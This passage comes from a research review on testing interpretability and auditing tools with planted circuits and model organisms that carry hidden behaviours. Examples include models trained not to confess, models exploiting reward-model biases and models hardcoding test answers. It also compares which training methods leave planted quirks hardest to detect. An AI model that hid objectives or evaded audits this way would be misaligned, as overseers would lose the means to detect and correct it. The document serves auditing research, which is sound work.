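| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned value | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
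| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| NAP with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

A rank correlation suits these scores because AUROC and CMD have different scales. Leaving out the random scores, seven methods have results for Gemma. In table order, their ranks on the planted network are 1, 2, 3, 4.5, 4.5, 6 and 7, with the tied methods sharing a rank. On Gemma they are 1, 4, 3, 2, 7, 5 and 6. The squared differences add up to 18.5, and Spearman's formula gives

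ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18.5)/(7 × 48) = 0.67

The next table shows the correlations for the seven methods that the team ran on all four models, with a correction for ties.

| | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted network | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 | | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen | | | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | | | | 0.96 |

For these methods, the ranking on any one of the real models predicts the ranking on the others much better than the ranking on the planted network does. This suggests that a researcher who wants to know which method will work on Llama would learn more from testing on GPT-2 than on the planted network, even though GPT-2 has no known circuit.

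The correlation between real models is weaker when the comparison includes methods that needed too much compute to run on Gemma and Llama. With all ten methods, the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen drops to 0.47, while the planted network's correlation is 0.65 with Qwen and −0.03 with GPT-2. Exact patching accounts for much of the mismatch between the planted network and GPT-2, since it was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted network. Without it, their correlation rises to 0.35.

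All these figures are imprecise. With ten methods, a correlation of 0.65 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.91. Five of the ten are also variants of one method, EAP. Random scores should give an AUROC of about 0.5, so the 0.44 in the table suggests that gaps of a few hundredths between methods may mean little.

#### What the planted network gets right and wrong

Choosing the method that did best on the planted network, EAP-IG with activations, would have worked well on this task. Its CMD was within 0.01 of the best on every real model. The runner-up would have been a poor choice because its CMD on GPT-2 was 0.29, while several methods reached 0.03. But EAP-IG with activations lost its advantage on two sets of school science questions, where its CMD on Llama was 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for EAP with contrasting prompts.

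Results on the planted network were most misleading for information flow routes, which tied there with EAP-IG on inputs at 0.71. On Gemma and Llama, information flow routes did worse than random scores, while EAP-IG was among the best methods.

The results for exact patching cast doubt on the one-sided argument described earlier. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on state-of-the-art language models. Exact patching did worse than random scores on the planted network but had the best CMD on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done worse because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. It also tests each connection separately, which can miss the combined effect of several. Under either explanation, its failure on the planted network isn't a reliable reason to reject it for GPT-2. Its success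 on GPT-2 doesn't prove that it found the right circuit either, because CMD measures only behaviour.

#### Different networks or different measures?

The planted network may rank methods differently because it works differently from a language model, or because AUROC and CMD measure different things. AUROC measures whether the correct connections rank above the others. CMD depends mostly on large circuits. The team calculated it from ten circuit sizes, and the two containing 20% and 50% of the connections carry about 80% of the weight that can affect the score. A method can therefore do well on CMD even if its circuit includes many unnecessary connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict how faithful they are.

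The choice of measure matters even among real models. Mueller and colleagues also reported the circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the faithfulness curve, which gives higher scores to circuits that do the task better than the full model. On CPR, the planted network's correlations with the four real models range from 0.29 to 0.58 for the same seven methods, and the real models' correlations with one another range from 0.38 to 0.86. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which CPR and CMD rank two methods in opposite order over twelve combinations of model and task. One method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. The other did far better on CMD, with 1 − CMD totaling 9.1 over the twelve combinations, against 1.0 for the first method.

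The simplest way to separate the two explanations would be to calculate CMD on the planted network too. If the correlations rose to the level found between real models, the measure would be the main reason they had been low, but if they stayed low, the planted network would be a poor stand-in for real models.

Comparing more methods would help too, but recent work has added scores only on real models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Its results include five new methods, none of them scored on the planted network. One of the five, which traces whole paths through the model, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task, so a good result on one real model doesn't guarantee a good result on another. MIB's table also lacks ACDC, the method that did best on InterpBench.

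A stronger test would also need larger models. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run, which excluded exact patching on Gemma and Llama. Frontier models are much larger than either, so whether a method is practical to run on them may matter more than its rank.

### Simplified models and unfamiliar inputs

A circuit is a simplified version of the whole model, and it may match the model on familiar inputs but not on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The transformers learned to close brackets almost perfectly in new arrangements, but were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

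The researchers then simplified the second attention layer. Attention compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from other tokens, and they reduced these vectors from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On familiar arrangements, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Anyone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

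Making the layer attend only to its highest-scoring token had the opposite effect. This simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. It still fails as a stand-in, because an auditor who relied on it would miss some of the original model's mistakes.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that they trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, than for those that several nearby clues can support. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that circuits, too, generalise poorly to examples chosen to break them.

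MIB tests circuits on new names, objects and sentence templates, but the task stays the same. With planted networks, the correct circuit may also change on new kinds of input. SIIT keeps components outside the planted circuit from affecting the output, but only on the kind of input used in training, so they may affect it on other inputs. Before using InterpBench to test how circuits generalise, a researcher would have to repeat the interventions on the new inputs to check that the planted circuit is still correct.

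## Testing auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

Model organisms are a more realistic test than planted circuits, because researchers can audit a complete language model with the same tools that developers use on frontier models. But the results vary greatly with how the researchers planted the behaviour.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning a finished chat model, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues used two kinds of data for AuditBench. For one kind, transcript distillation, they prompted a version of Claude to act out a behaviour, such as flattering every user, and trained the target model to imitate the resulting chats. Each dataset contained 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations.

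For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used no demonstrations. They wrote 40,000 made-up documents reporting that a fictitious model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour when researchers evaluated it. After training on these documents, the target receives a standing instruction that it is PRISM-4, with no mention of how PRISM-4 behaves. The idea is that the model will act on what it has come to believe about PRISM-4. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs.

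A third option is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The preferred response is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two answers about baking a cake differ only in the oven temperature. Shared features such as tone and layout largely cancel out in the difference, so the model mainly learns the temperature. A model trained to imitate transcripts also learns the tone and layout.

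Many organisms confess to their planted behaviour when asked, which would make an audit trivial. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that drew confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the organisms to imitate the rewritten chats, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The KTO organisms confessed less often.

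### Early successes

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The model exploited fictional biases of a reward model, much like the Haiku variant that puts chocolate into every recipe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama version of the model as its main test. It explains that the model is hard to audit because Anthropic trained it never to admit what it was doing, and because the biases are invented, so an outsider can't recognise them from the model's answers.

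Human auditors are scarce and can't fairly test the same model again once they know its planted behaviour. AuditBench replaces them with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which chats with the organism and can use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Another language model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The agent makes 16 attempts for each combination of organism and tool, and researchers compare its success rate with each tool to the 35.5% it reaches by chatting alone.

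The test is lenient because it allows ten guesses. Every AuditBench model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues did include two harmless models in their audit for sabotage, and flagged neither.

The agent in AuditBench had its highest success rate, 58.0%, with a tool that has the organism continue the opening of a text, outside any chat. A second model writes many varied openings. The white-box tools, which read or change activations, did less well, and their value depended on how the organism was trained. The table shows the change in the agent's success rate from adding a white-box tool, averaged over SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

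| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Trained not to confess by imitation | Trained not to confess with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

A developer who tested only on the organisms in the top left cell would conclude that white-box tools help, but the tools seem to do harm on the KTO organisms. Much of the harm comes from steering towards honesty, which lowered success to 22.3% across all organisms. Steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, which led the agent to waste effort on false leads. The other four tools probably made little difference on the KTO organisms.

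A tool's score also depends on the agent that uses it. One organism cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. SAE latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent followed the evidence well with another organism, which is hostile to AI regulation. It detected the hostility in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 with SAEs and in 14 with an activation oracle. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the tool is poor.

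#### When the training data leaks out

Much of the text-continuation tool's lead comes from the organisms trained on documents. It exposed 87% of their planted behaviours when they had learned by imitation not to confess, and 83% when they had learned this through KTO. On transcript-trained organisms that had gone through KTO, no tool improved on chatting alone by more than 2.1 points.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* suggests an explanation. The researchers collected 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench organisms trained on documents, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. Asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, one organism answered that it was the way PRISM-4 offered personalised praise. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the organism's hidden behaviour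 as documented fact.

When an auditor asks a model with a planted behaviour for free text, the model may reproduce its training data. An auditing tool would probably lose this advantage on a frontier model with an accidental flaw. But Arcadia Alignment counted such leaks only in 14-billion-parameter model organisms, and AuditBench's main results come from the 70-billion-parameter ones, which may leak less.

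### Traces on unrelated text

White-box tools can benefit from a similar artefact in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and six played the word game Taboo. The last had acquired a preference for cats from another model by training on seemingly unrelated number sequences.

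The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and compared activations in the middle layer. They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here h′ⱼ is the organism's activation at token j, and hⱼ is the original model's. The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, so a change that mattered only in relevant conversations should have been nearly invisible.

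The training topic was easy to see in the difference. The team used Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt about repeating words and records which tokens the model predicts next. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the topic. Steering with the difference revealed the topic just as clearly. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model organism trained on cake baking began to write about a "Cake Baking Method".

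They then gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each organism had learned. With the readings and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad topic for 91% of the organisms and most of the details for 30%. Without the readings, but with 50 questions, it identified the broad topic for 39% and most of the details for 1%.

#### Why the trace appears

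Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always being ready to write about cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the original model's value and left the rest alone:

h* = h′ − P(h′ − h), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

As expected, the organism then predicted its own training data less well. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, so the trace had been making those predictions worse. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the result on ordinary text was unclear because replacing activations along almost any direction did some damage.

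Unlike narrow training, ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. In a test on ten organisms, the agent did about as well when the reference model had not yet had any chat training, so the narrow trace was strong enough to show through the changes from chat training. These results give some support to the earlier worry about tools that merely detect the marks of artificial training.

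#### Mixing in other data

A natural remedy is to make the training less narrow. The team held the number of documents about false facts at 40,000 and added ordinary text. Even one ordinary text for every ten of these documents substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. A grade of 2 means that the agent identified the topic.

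But the added text could also weaken the planted beliefs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This weakening was much smaller in the other two models.

Karvonen and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they tested activation oracles. They trained six models on bad advice, which is known to make some models misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, included to avoid an artificial trace. Only one of the six models then showed the broader misalignment. A tool may therefore find less in a model trained on mixed data because the trace has faded or because the model has less of the behaviour.

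### The same quirk, planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing organisms that show the same behaviour about equally often. They planted three harmless quirks. CakeBake is a set of eight false beliefs about baking, such as that the oven should be set to 450°F. ItalianFood is a preference for Italian dishes, and MilitarySubmarine is a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military topics.

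The researchers used two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and seven training methods. Six add the quirk to a finished model by training it on preference pairs, transcripts or documents, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, mixes quirk examples into ordinary preference training instead of using a separate fine-tuning step. OLMo's developers published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with quirk examples making up less than 2.5% of about 380,000 pairs. For Gemma, they ran the same preference training on the finished model.

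Three quirks, two models and seven methods give 42 organisms. Fourteen repeats with reshuffled data and five submarine models trained on newly generated data bring the total to 61.

#### Matching the behaviour

A model that mentions submarines in every answer may be easier to interpret than one that rarely does, so a difference between training methods might only reflect how strongly each one planted the quirk. To control for this, the researchers measured the quirk expression rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts that show the quirk. They then adjusted the training length and learning rate of the other methods so that their rates matched the integrated model's.

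On 435 test prompts, the quirk rates were about 30% for CakeBake, 12% for ItalianFood and 75% for MilitarySubmarine, compared with about 3%, 3% and 15% to 21% in the original models. On irrelevant prompts, the quirks almost never appeared in the organisms used for the main results. The team also had a language model look for the quirks in ordinary output, and excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main analysis after it detected the quirk in some of them.

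The matching was good but not perfect. For example, rates among the OLMo cake models ranged from 23% to 31%, each with a standard error of about 2 points.

#### How readable the quirks were

The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that they first fitted to ordinary text. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between the organism and an earlier model without the quirk. For the oracles, they collected these differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and asked the oracles only general questions. They gave the oracles' descriptions, 250 at a time, to a language model that had not been told about the quirk, and used it to predict what the training had changed.

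Logit lens results illustrate how much readability can vary between models that behave almost the same. The scores below, for OLMo submarine models, are the average total probability of quirk-related words among the lens's top 100 tokens.

| Training method | Quirk expression rate | Score at second-to-last layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
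| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts only | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the model trained only on transcripts scores 20 times as high as the integrated model, although the integrated model shows the quirk slightly more often. One layer earlier, the transcript model has the lowest score of all. As with the natural language autoencoder, an auditor's conclusion could depend heavily on which layer they choose. The team reports the best layer for each organism.

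The ranking of the training methods also changed from quirk to quirk. The rankings on the two base models were largely similar for ItalianFood but clearly different for CakeBake. When the researchers generated new data for the submarine quirk, the logit lens and steering revealed less than before, and the ranking changed again.

Random variation in training is unlikely to explain these differences, because reshuffling the data had little effect. But the team had the resources to run this check only for CakeBake, the quirk on which the tools generally did worst, so the scores had less room to vary.

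The most consistent result was that integrated training made quirks harder to read. With oracles and steering, the integrated model was the hardest or second-hardest to read for essentially every quirk and both base models. Results with the logit lens were less consistent, since integration did not make the ItalianFood quirk harder to read.

#### Students that learn from other organisms

The current version of the study adds 96 models made by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Each teacher was either an organism or a model that was only instructed to show the quirk, and its student was always built on the other base model. The researchers again matched the expression rates and tested the students with activation oracles.

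| Organisms | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated organisms only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given preference training after the original training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

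Oracles identified the quirk 2.5 times as often in directly trained organisms as in students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are readable partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from answers in the teacher's normal style, so it may acquire the quirk without picking up the unnatural style.

Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Student models whose teachers had only been instructed to show the quirk were among the easiest to read. Some of these students showed it on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary output, so they are not a clean comparison.

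#### Mixing again

In the study, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make an organism harder to read. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. For the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had been trained on transcripts, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had been trained on documents.

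This conflicts with Minder and colleagues, who found large reductions with much less added data. One likely reason is that they didn't hold behaviour constant, so some of their mixed models may have been harder to read because they had learned less. This explanation fits Llama better than the other two models, which kept most of their false beliefs. Another difference is that Minder and colleagues added web text to documents, while most of the later comparisons added chat data to transcripts or preference pairs. About 36% of that chat dataset was duplicates, which made it less varied than it should have been.

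The disagreement matters for other tests that rely on mixing to make their model organisms realistic, because a tool that succeeds on a mixed organism could still be detecting an artefact of the training.

#### Without a reference model

Auditing a model organism is easier when it can be compared with a reference, meaning an earlier version of the same model. Without a reference, oracles and the logit lens usually did worse, and the pattern of differences between training methods changed. For ItalianFood, oracle accuracy varied widely between training methods with a reference but was roughly constant without one. So even the ranking of organisms by difficulty may not apply to a frontier model that has no suitable reference.

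SAEs did poorly even with a reference. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 organisms had more quirk-related latents than the researchers would expect from noise. They tested just one ready-made SAE at one layer, so other SAEs might do better. The first version of the study included SAEs among its four main tools, but the current version moves them to an appendix.

### What a comparison of organisms can't measure

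Models with a billion parameters are very small by current standards, and a larger model might represent a quirk differently. But the AuditBench results make it unlikely that size alone explains the instability. On AuditBench's 70-billion-parameter organisms, average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly their organisms showed each behaviour, so differences in strength may explain part of this gap. Neither study tests large models with matched behaviour.

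The harmless quirks are harder to defend as stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. Cakes, Italian food and submarines each have their own vocabulary, which suits tools that turn activations into words. A tendency to deceive, or to underperform on purpose, can appear in a conversation about anything. That might make it harder for the tools to detect, or it might be easier if models represent deception in a similar way across topics. Tests on these three quirks can't show which is true.

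Equal expression rates also don't guarantee equal behaviour. Two models could both mention submarines in 75% of their answers, one in passing and the other at length. Szablewski and colleagues suspected, in their account of the first version, that their methods produced such differences. Training students on a teacher's actual answers partly addresses the problem, because the students should then resemble the teacher in more than frequency. But each student also has a different base model from its teacher, and not every student closely matched its teacher's rate. One submarine student showed the quirk in 67% of answers, compared with 77.5% for its teacher.

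The study also doesn't show whether the best tool on one organism is the best on another. It measures oracles by accuracy, steering by a grade from 1 to 5, and the lenses by probability, so the scores aren't directly comparable. AuditBench uses one scale for all its tools, and it found that the usefulness of several tools changed with the training method.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers compared results across many models with planted behaviours but included no behaviour that arose naturally. They therefore can't calculate the correlation between synthetic and real scores, or know how much any tool's performance differs between the two.

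Their results still limit how accurate the synthetic scores can be. Suppose a tool scores S₁ on one kind of organism and S₂ on another, and R on a real flaw. Then

max(|S₁ − R|, |S₂ − R|) ≥ |S₁ − S₂| / 2

Oracles averaged 41.1% on directly trained organisms and 16.3% on students. These averages are 24.8 points apart, so at least one must differ by 12.4 points or more from the oracles' accuracy on any given accidental flaw. This calculation doesn't show which one, and accidental flaws may vary in readability as much as planted ones do.

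The organisms that are hardest to audit aren't necessarily the most realistic. Integrated training resembles one way a flaw could arise, through a small share of bad examples in a large preference dataset. But the researchers wrote those examples on purpose and changed only one phase of training. They expect quirks planted earlier to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this. An organism can also be hard to read for an unrealistic reason, such as damage to the model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the organisms and found that the less damaged ones were easier to read with the logit lens. There is no way yet to tell which kind of organism comes closest to a frontier model with a real flaw, so both Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues advise testing each tool on many kinds.

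## Varying how the benchmark is built: domain randomization

The advice to test auditing tools on many kinds of organism resembles domain randomization, in which roboticists vary a simulator's settings during training and hope that reality will look like one more variation.

### An object detector trained on unrealistic images

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a simulator, and the team did not try to make them look real. Every surface had a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. The simulator also varied the lights, the objects' positions, the image noise, the camera's position and angle, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table.

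The team tested detectors for eight geometric shapes on 480 webcam photographs. The average error in locating the object was about 1.5 cm, compared with only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot guided by two of the detectors picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, some on very cluttered tables.

The team left out one kind of variation at a time to see which kinds mattered. The table shows the average error on real photographs.

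| Training images | Object alone | With irrelevant objects |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of variation | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm |
| No image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm |

A detector trained on images without irrelevant objects did almost as well as the full version on a tidy table, so a test on tidy tables would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy also dropped considerably when the team used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting across 10,000 training images.

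### When theory says it works

The usual procedure, as *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes it, is to list the simulator's parameters, give each one an interval, and draw a new value for each at the start of every episode, meaning one simulated attempt at the task. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, treat this as a distribution ν over simulators M. Ideally, training finds the policy with the best average performance:

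π_DR = arg max E[V(π, M)], with M drawn from ν

V(π, M) is the expected total reward of policy π in simulator M. Chen and colleagues ask how much less reward this policy earns in the real environment than the best possible policy would. This loss differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy's reward in simulation with its reward in the real environment.

If reality matches one of the simulators, the policy with the best average across them, π_DR, also has a limited loss in reality. Suppose that some policy loses at most C in every one of N equally likely simulators. Then π_DR's average loss is also at most C, so its losses add up to at most N × C. Since no loss can be negative, π_DR loses at most N × C in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality. With ten simulators and a C of 1 point, it loses at most 10 points in reality.

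The full theory needs several conditions:

- The real environment is one of the simulators in the set.
- The robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, so no mistake is permanent.
- The policy remembers what has happened so far, which lets it work out what kind of environment it is in.
- If there are infinitely many simulators, training has a real chance of drawing one close to reality, and the policy's performance changes smoothly among simulators that close.

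Chen and colleagues show that without the second or fourth condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which is the worst possible rate. Memory and recoverable mistakes matter less for a detector or probe that makes a single prediction, but the averaging argument and the condition that reality lies within the range still apply.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

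If the range is too narrow, reality falls outside it, as cluttered tables did for the detector trained without irrelevant objects. If the range is too wide, the theoretical guarantee weakens. With continuous settings, the N in the argument becomes 1/p, where p is the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. If a team doubles the ranges of five independent settings, p falls by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and the main part of the limit on the loss becomes 32 times as large. The actual loss may be much smaller than this limit.

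Experiments also show that randomizing over a wide range of conditions can do harm. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on very different conditions may become overly cautious, because it prefers actions that are safe in all of them. Training can also fail to find the policy with the best average performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trained a simulated running robot on friction values from 0.5 to 1.5, and domain randomization produced the most robust policy. With values from 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomization did worse than training against an adversary, even though the test conditions matched the training conditions.

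There is probably no generally correct width for the randomization range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared three learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, with five levels of randomization from none to extensive. All three could benefit from randomization, but the effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the level of randomization and the test conditions. Some roboticists therefore adjust the range during development. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one method that widens the range as the policy improves and another that estimates it from real data.

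### Varying the training data or varying the test

Interpretability researchers can apply domain randomization to a method's training data. They could do this for the circuit finder that Tan and colleagues trained on 25 planted networks, or for probes trained on synthetic text. More varied examples might make such methods more robust, for the same reasons as in robotics.

Researchers can also vary a benchmark to test the robustness of a conclusion, such as that one SAE design finds more features than another. The test does not itself improve either design. If the conclusion still holds in every configuration, and a real model behaves like one of them, it holds for the real model too.

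Too wide a range causes a different problem for benchmarks than for robots. A robot has to learn one policy for the whole range, but a researcher can train a new SAE for each configuration, so extreme configurations don't make the SAEs worse on the others. A conclusion that holds across a wider range is better supported, but a failure in a configuration that no real model resembles is a poor reason to reject it.

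### Does the ordering of SAE designs survive?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed one property of SynthSAEBench at a time and retrained their five SAE designs.

| Property | Standard setting | Settings tested | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation scale | 0.1 | 0 to 0.25 | F1 falls slightly as correlation rises |
| Factors behind the correlations | 25 | 1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Firing rates | Standard | Lower, for example half | Same overall pattern |
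| Standard deviation of firing strength | About 0.5 | 0.5 to 10 | MCC rises and F1 falls for every design |
| Hierarchy | 4 children per feature, 3 levels below the root | 2 children, 6 levels | Same overall pattern |

Matryoshka SAEs generally kept the best feature quality, and Matching Pursuit SAEs kept the best reconstruction. The clearest exception was that standard SAEs, which use a simple penalty to keep latents sparse, had the best MCC when firing strengths varied widely, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

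This stability is encouraging, but two of the ranges are less informative than they look. The correlations stay weak throughout. According to the paper's appendix, the generator scales down all the correlation weights whenever the shared factors would explain more than 99% of any one feature's variance. With 16,384 features and 25 factors, this should happen at a correlation scale of about 0.125. Raising the scale to 0.25 would then have no effect, and the typical correlation between the numbers that decide whether two features fire would never exceed about 0.08. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strongly correlated features, apart from those linked by the hierarchy.

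The range for firing strength has the opposite problem, an implausible upper end. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero. For a feature with a mean strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, this happens in 31% of the samples in which the feature should fire. The feature adds nothing to the activation in those samples but still counts as present under the paper's definition. A latent that misses it loses recall, so part of the fall in F1 is an artefact. The surprising result for standard SAEs also comes from the high end of this range, so it is weak evidence against Matryoshka SAEs.

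Changing one property at a time can't reveal interactions either. Matryoshka SAEs might keep their lead with a deep hierarchy or with crowded features, but lose it with both. All the SAEs also had 4,096 latents, so the test didn't cover other sizes. And although the lead was stable across most changes to the data, it disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues used different training settings and a slightly different score, as described earlier. A robustness test should therefore vary the training and scoring of the SAEs as well as the data.

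### Do the benchmark measures survive?

Chanin used the same approach to check the audit of SAEBench, testing whether each measure still tracks true feature recovery (MCC) when the synthetic model changes. One variant halves all the firing rates, another multiplies them by 1.5, and a third multiplies the standard deviation of the firing strengths by 2.5. Chanin trained five new SAEs on each variant, with different numbers of active latents. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with MCC.

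| Synthetic model | SAEs compared | Sparse probing (16 latents) | SCR (10 latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Firing rates halved | 5 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Firing rates × 1.5 | 5 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Spread of firing strengths × 2.5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

SCR's correlation with MCC varies from 0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin cites as a reason to avoid SCR. Chanin argues in one appendix that this difference is too large for sampling noise to explain, but acknowledges in another that it combines real differences between the models with noise from using a single set of tasks. The second explanation fits the numbers better. With five SAEs, Fisher's formula gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.09 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.90 and −0.90 to 0.86 for a correlation of −0.10. These intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could be the same.

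The correlation for sparse probing, which Chanin recommends, varies just as much, from 1.00 to 0.00. Chanin attributes the zero to MCC not changing steadily with the number of active latents on that variant. That may be right, but the zero also shows how much a correlation across five SAEs depends on which five they are. Across the three variants, sparse probing has a higher average than SCR (0.63 against 0.37) and a slightly better worst case. The stronger evidence against SCR is still that it scored a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones.

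The variants also cast doubt on a finding from the standard model. In that model, sparse probing scores on rare features that the SAE has no room for were nearly unrelated to SAE quality, as they should be (correlation 0.23). The correlation rose to 0.73 when features fired more often and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. Chanin suggests that when rare features fire often enough, a probe can detect them through latents for related features.

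TPP looked better on the variants. Its correlation with MCC, on the features it is meant to test, was 0.18 on the standard model and between 0.65 and 0.77 on the variants. But these figures include three deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one. Those are four of the nine SAEs on each variant but only four of the 39 on the standard model. TPP may therefore have done better on the variants mainly because working SAEs are easy to tell from broken ones.

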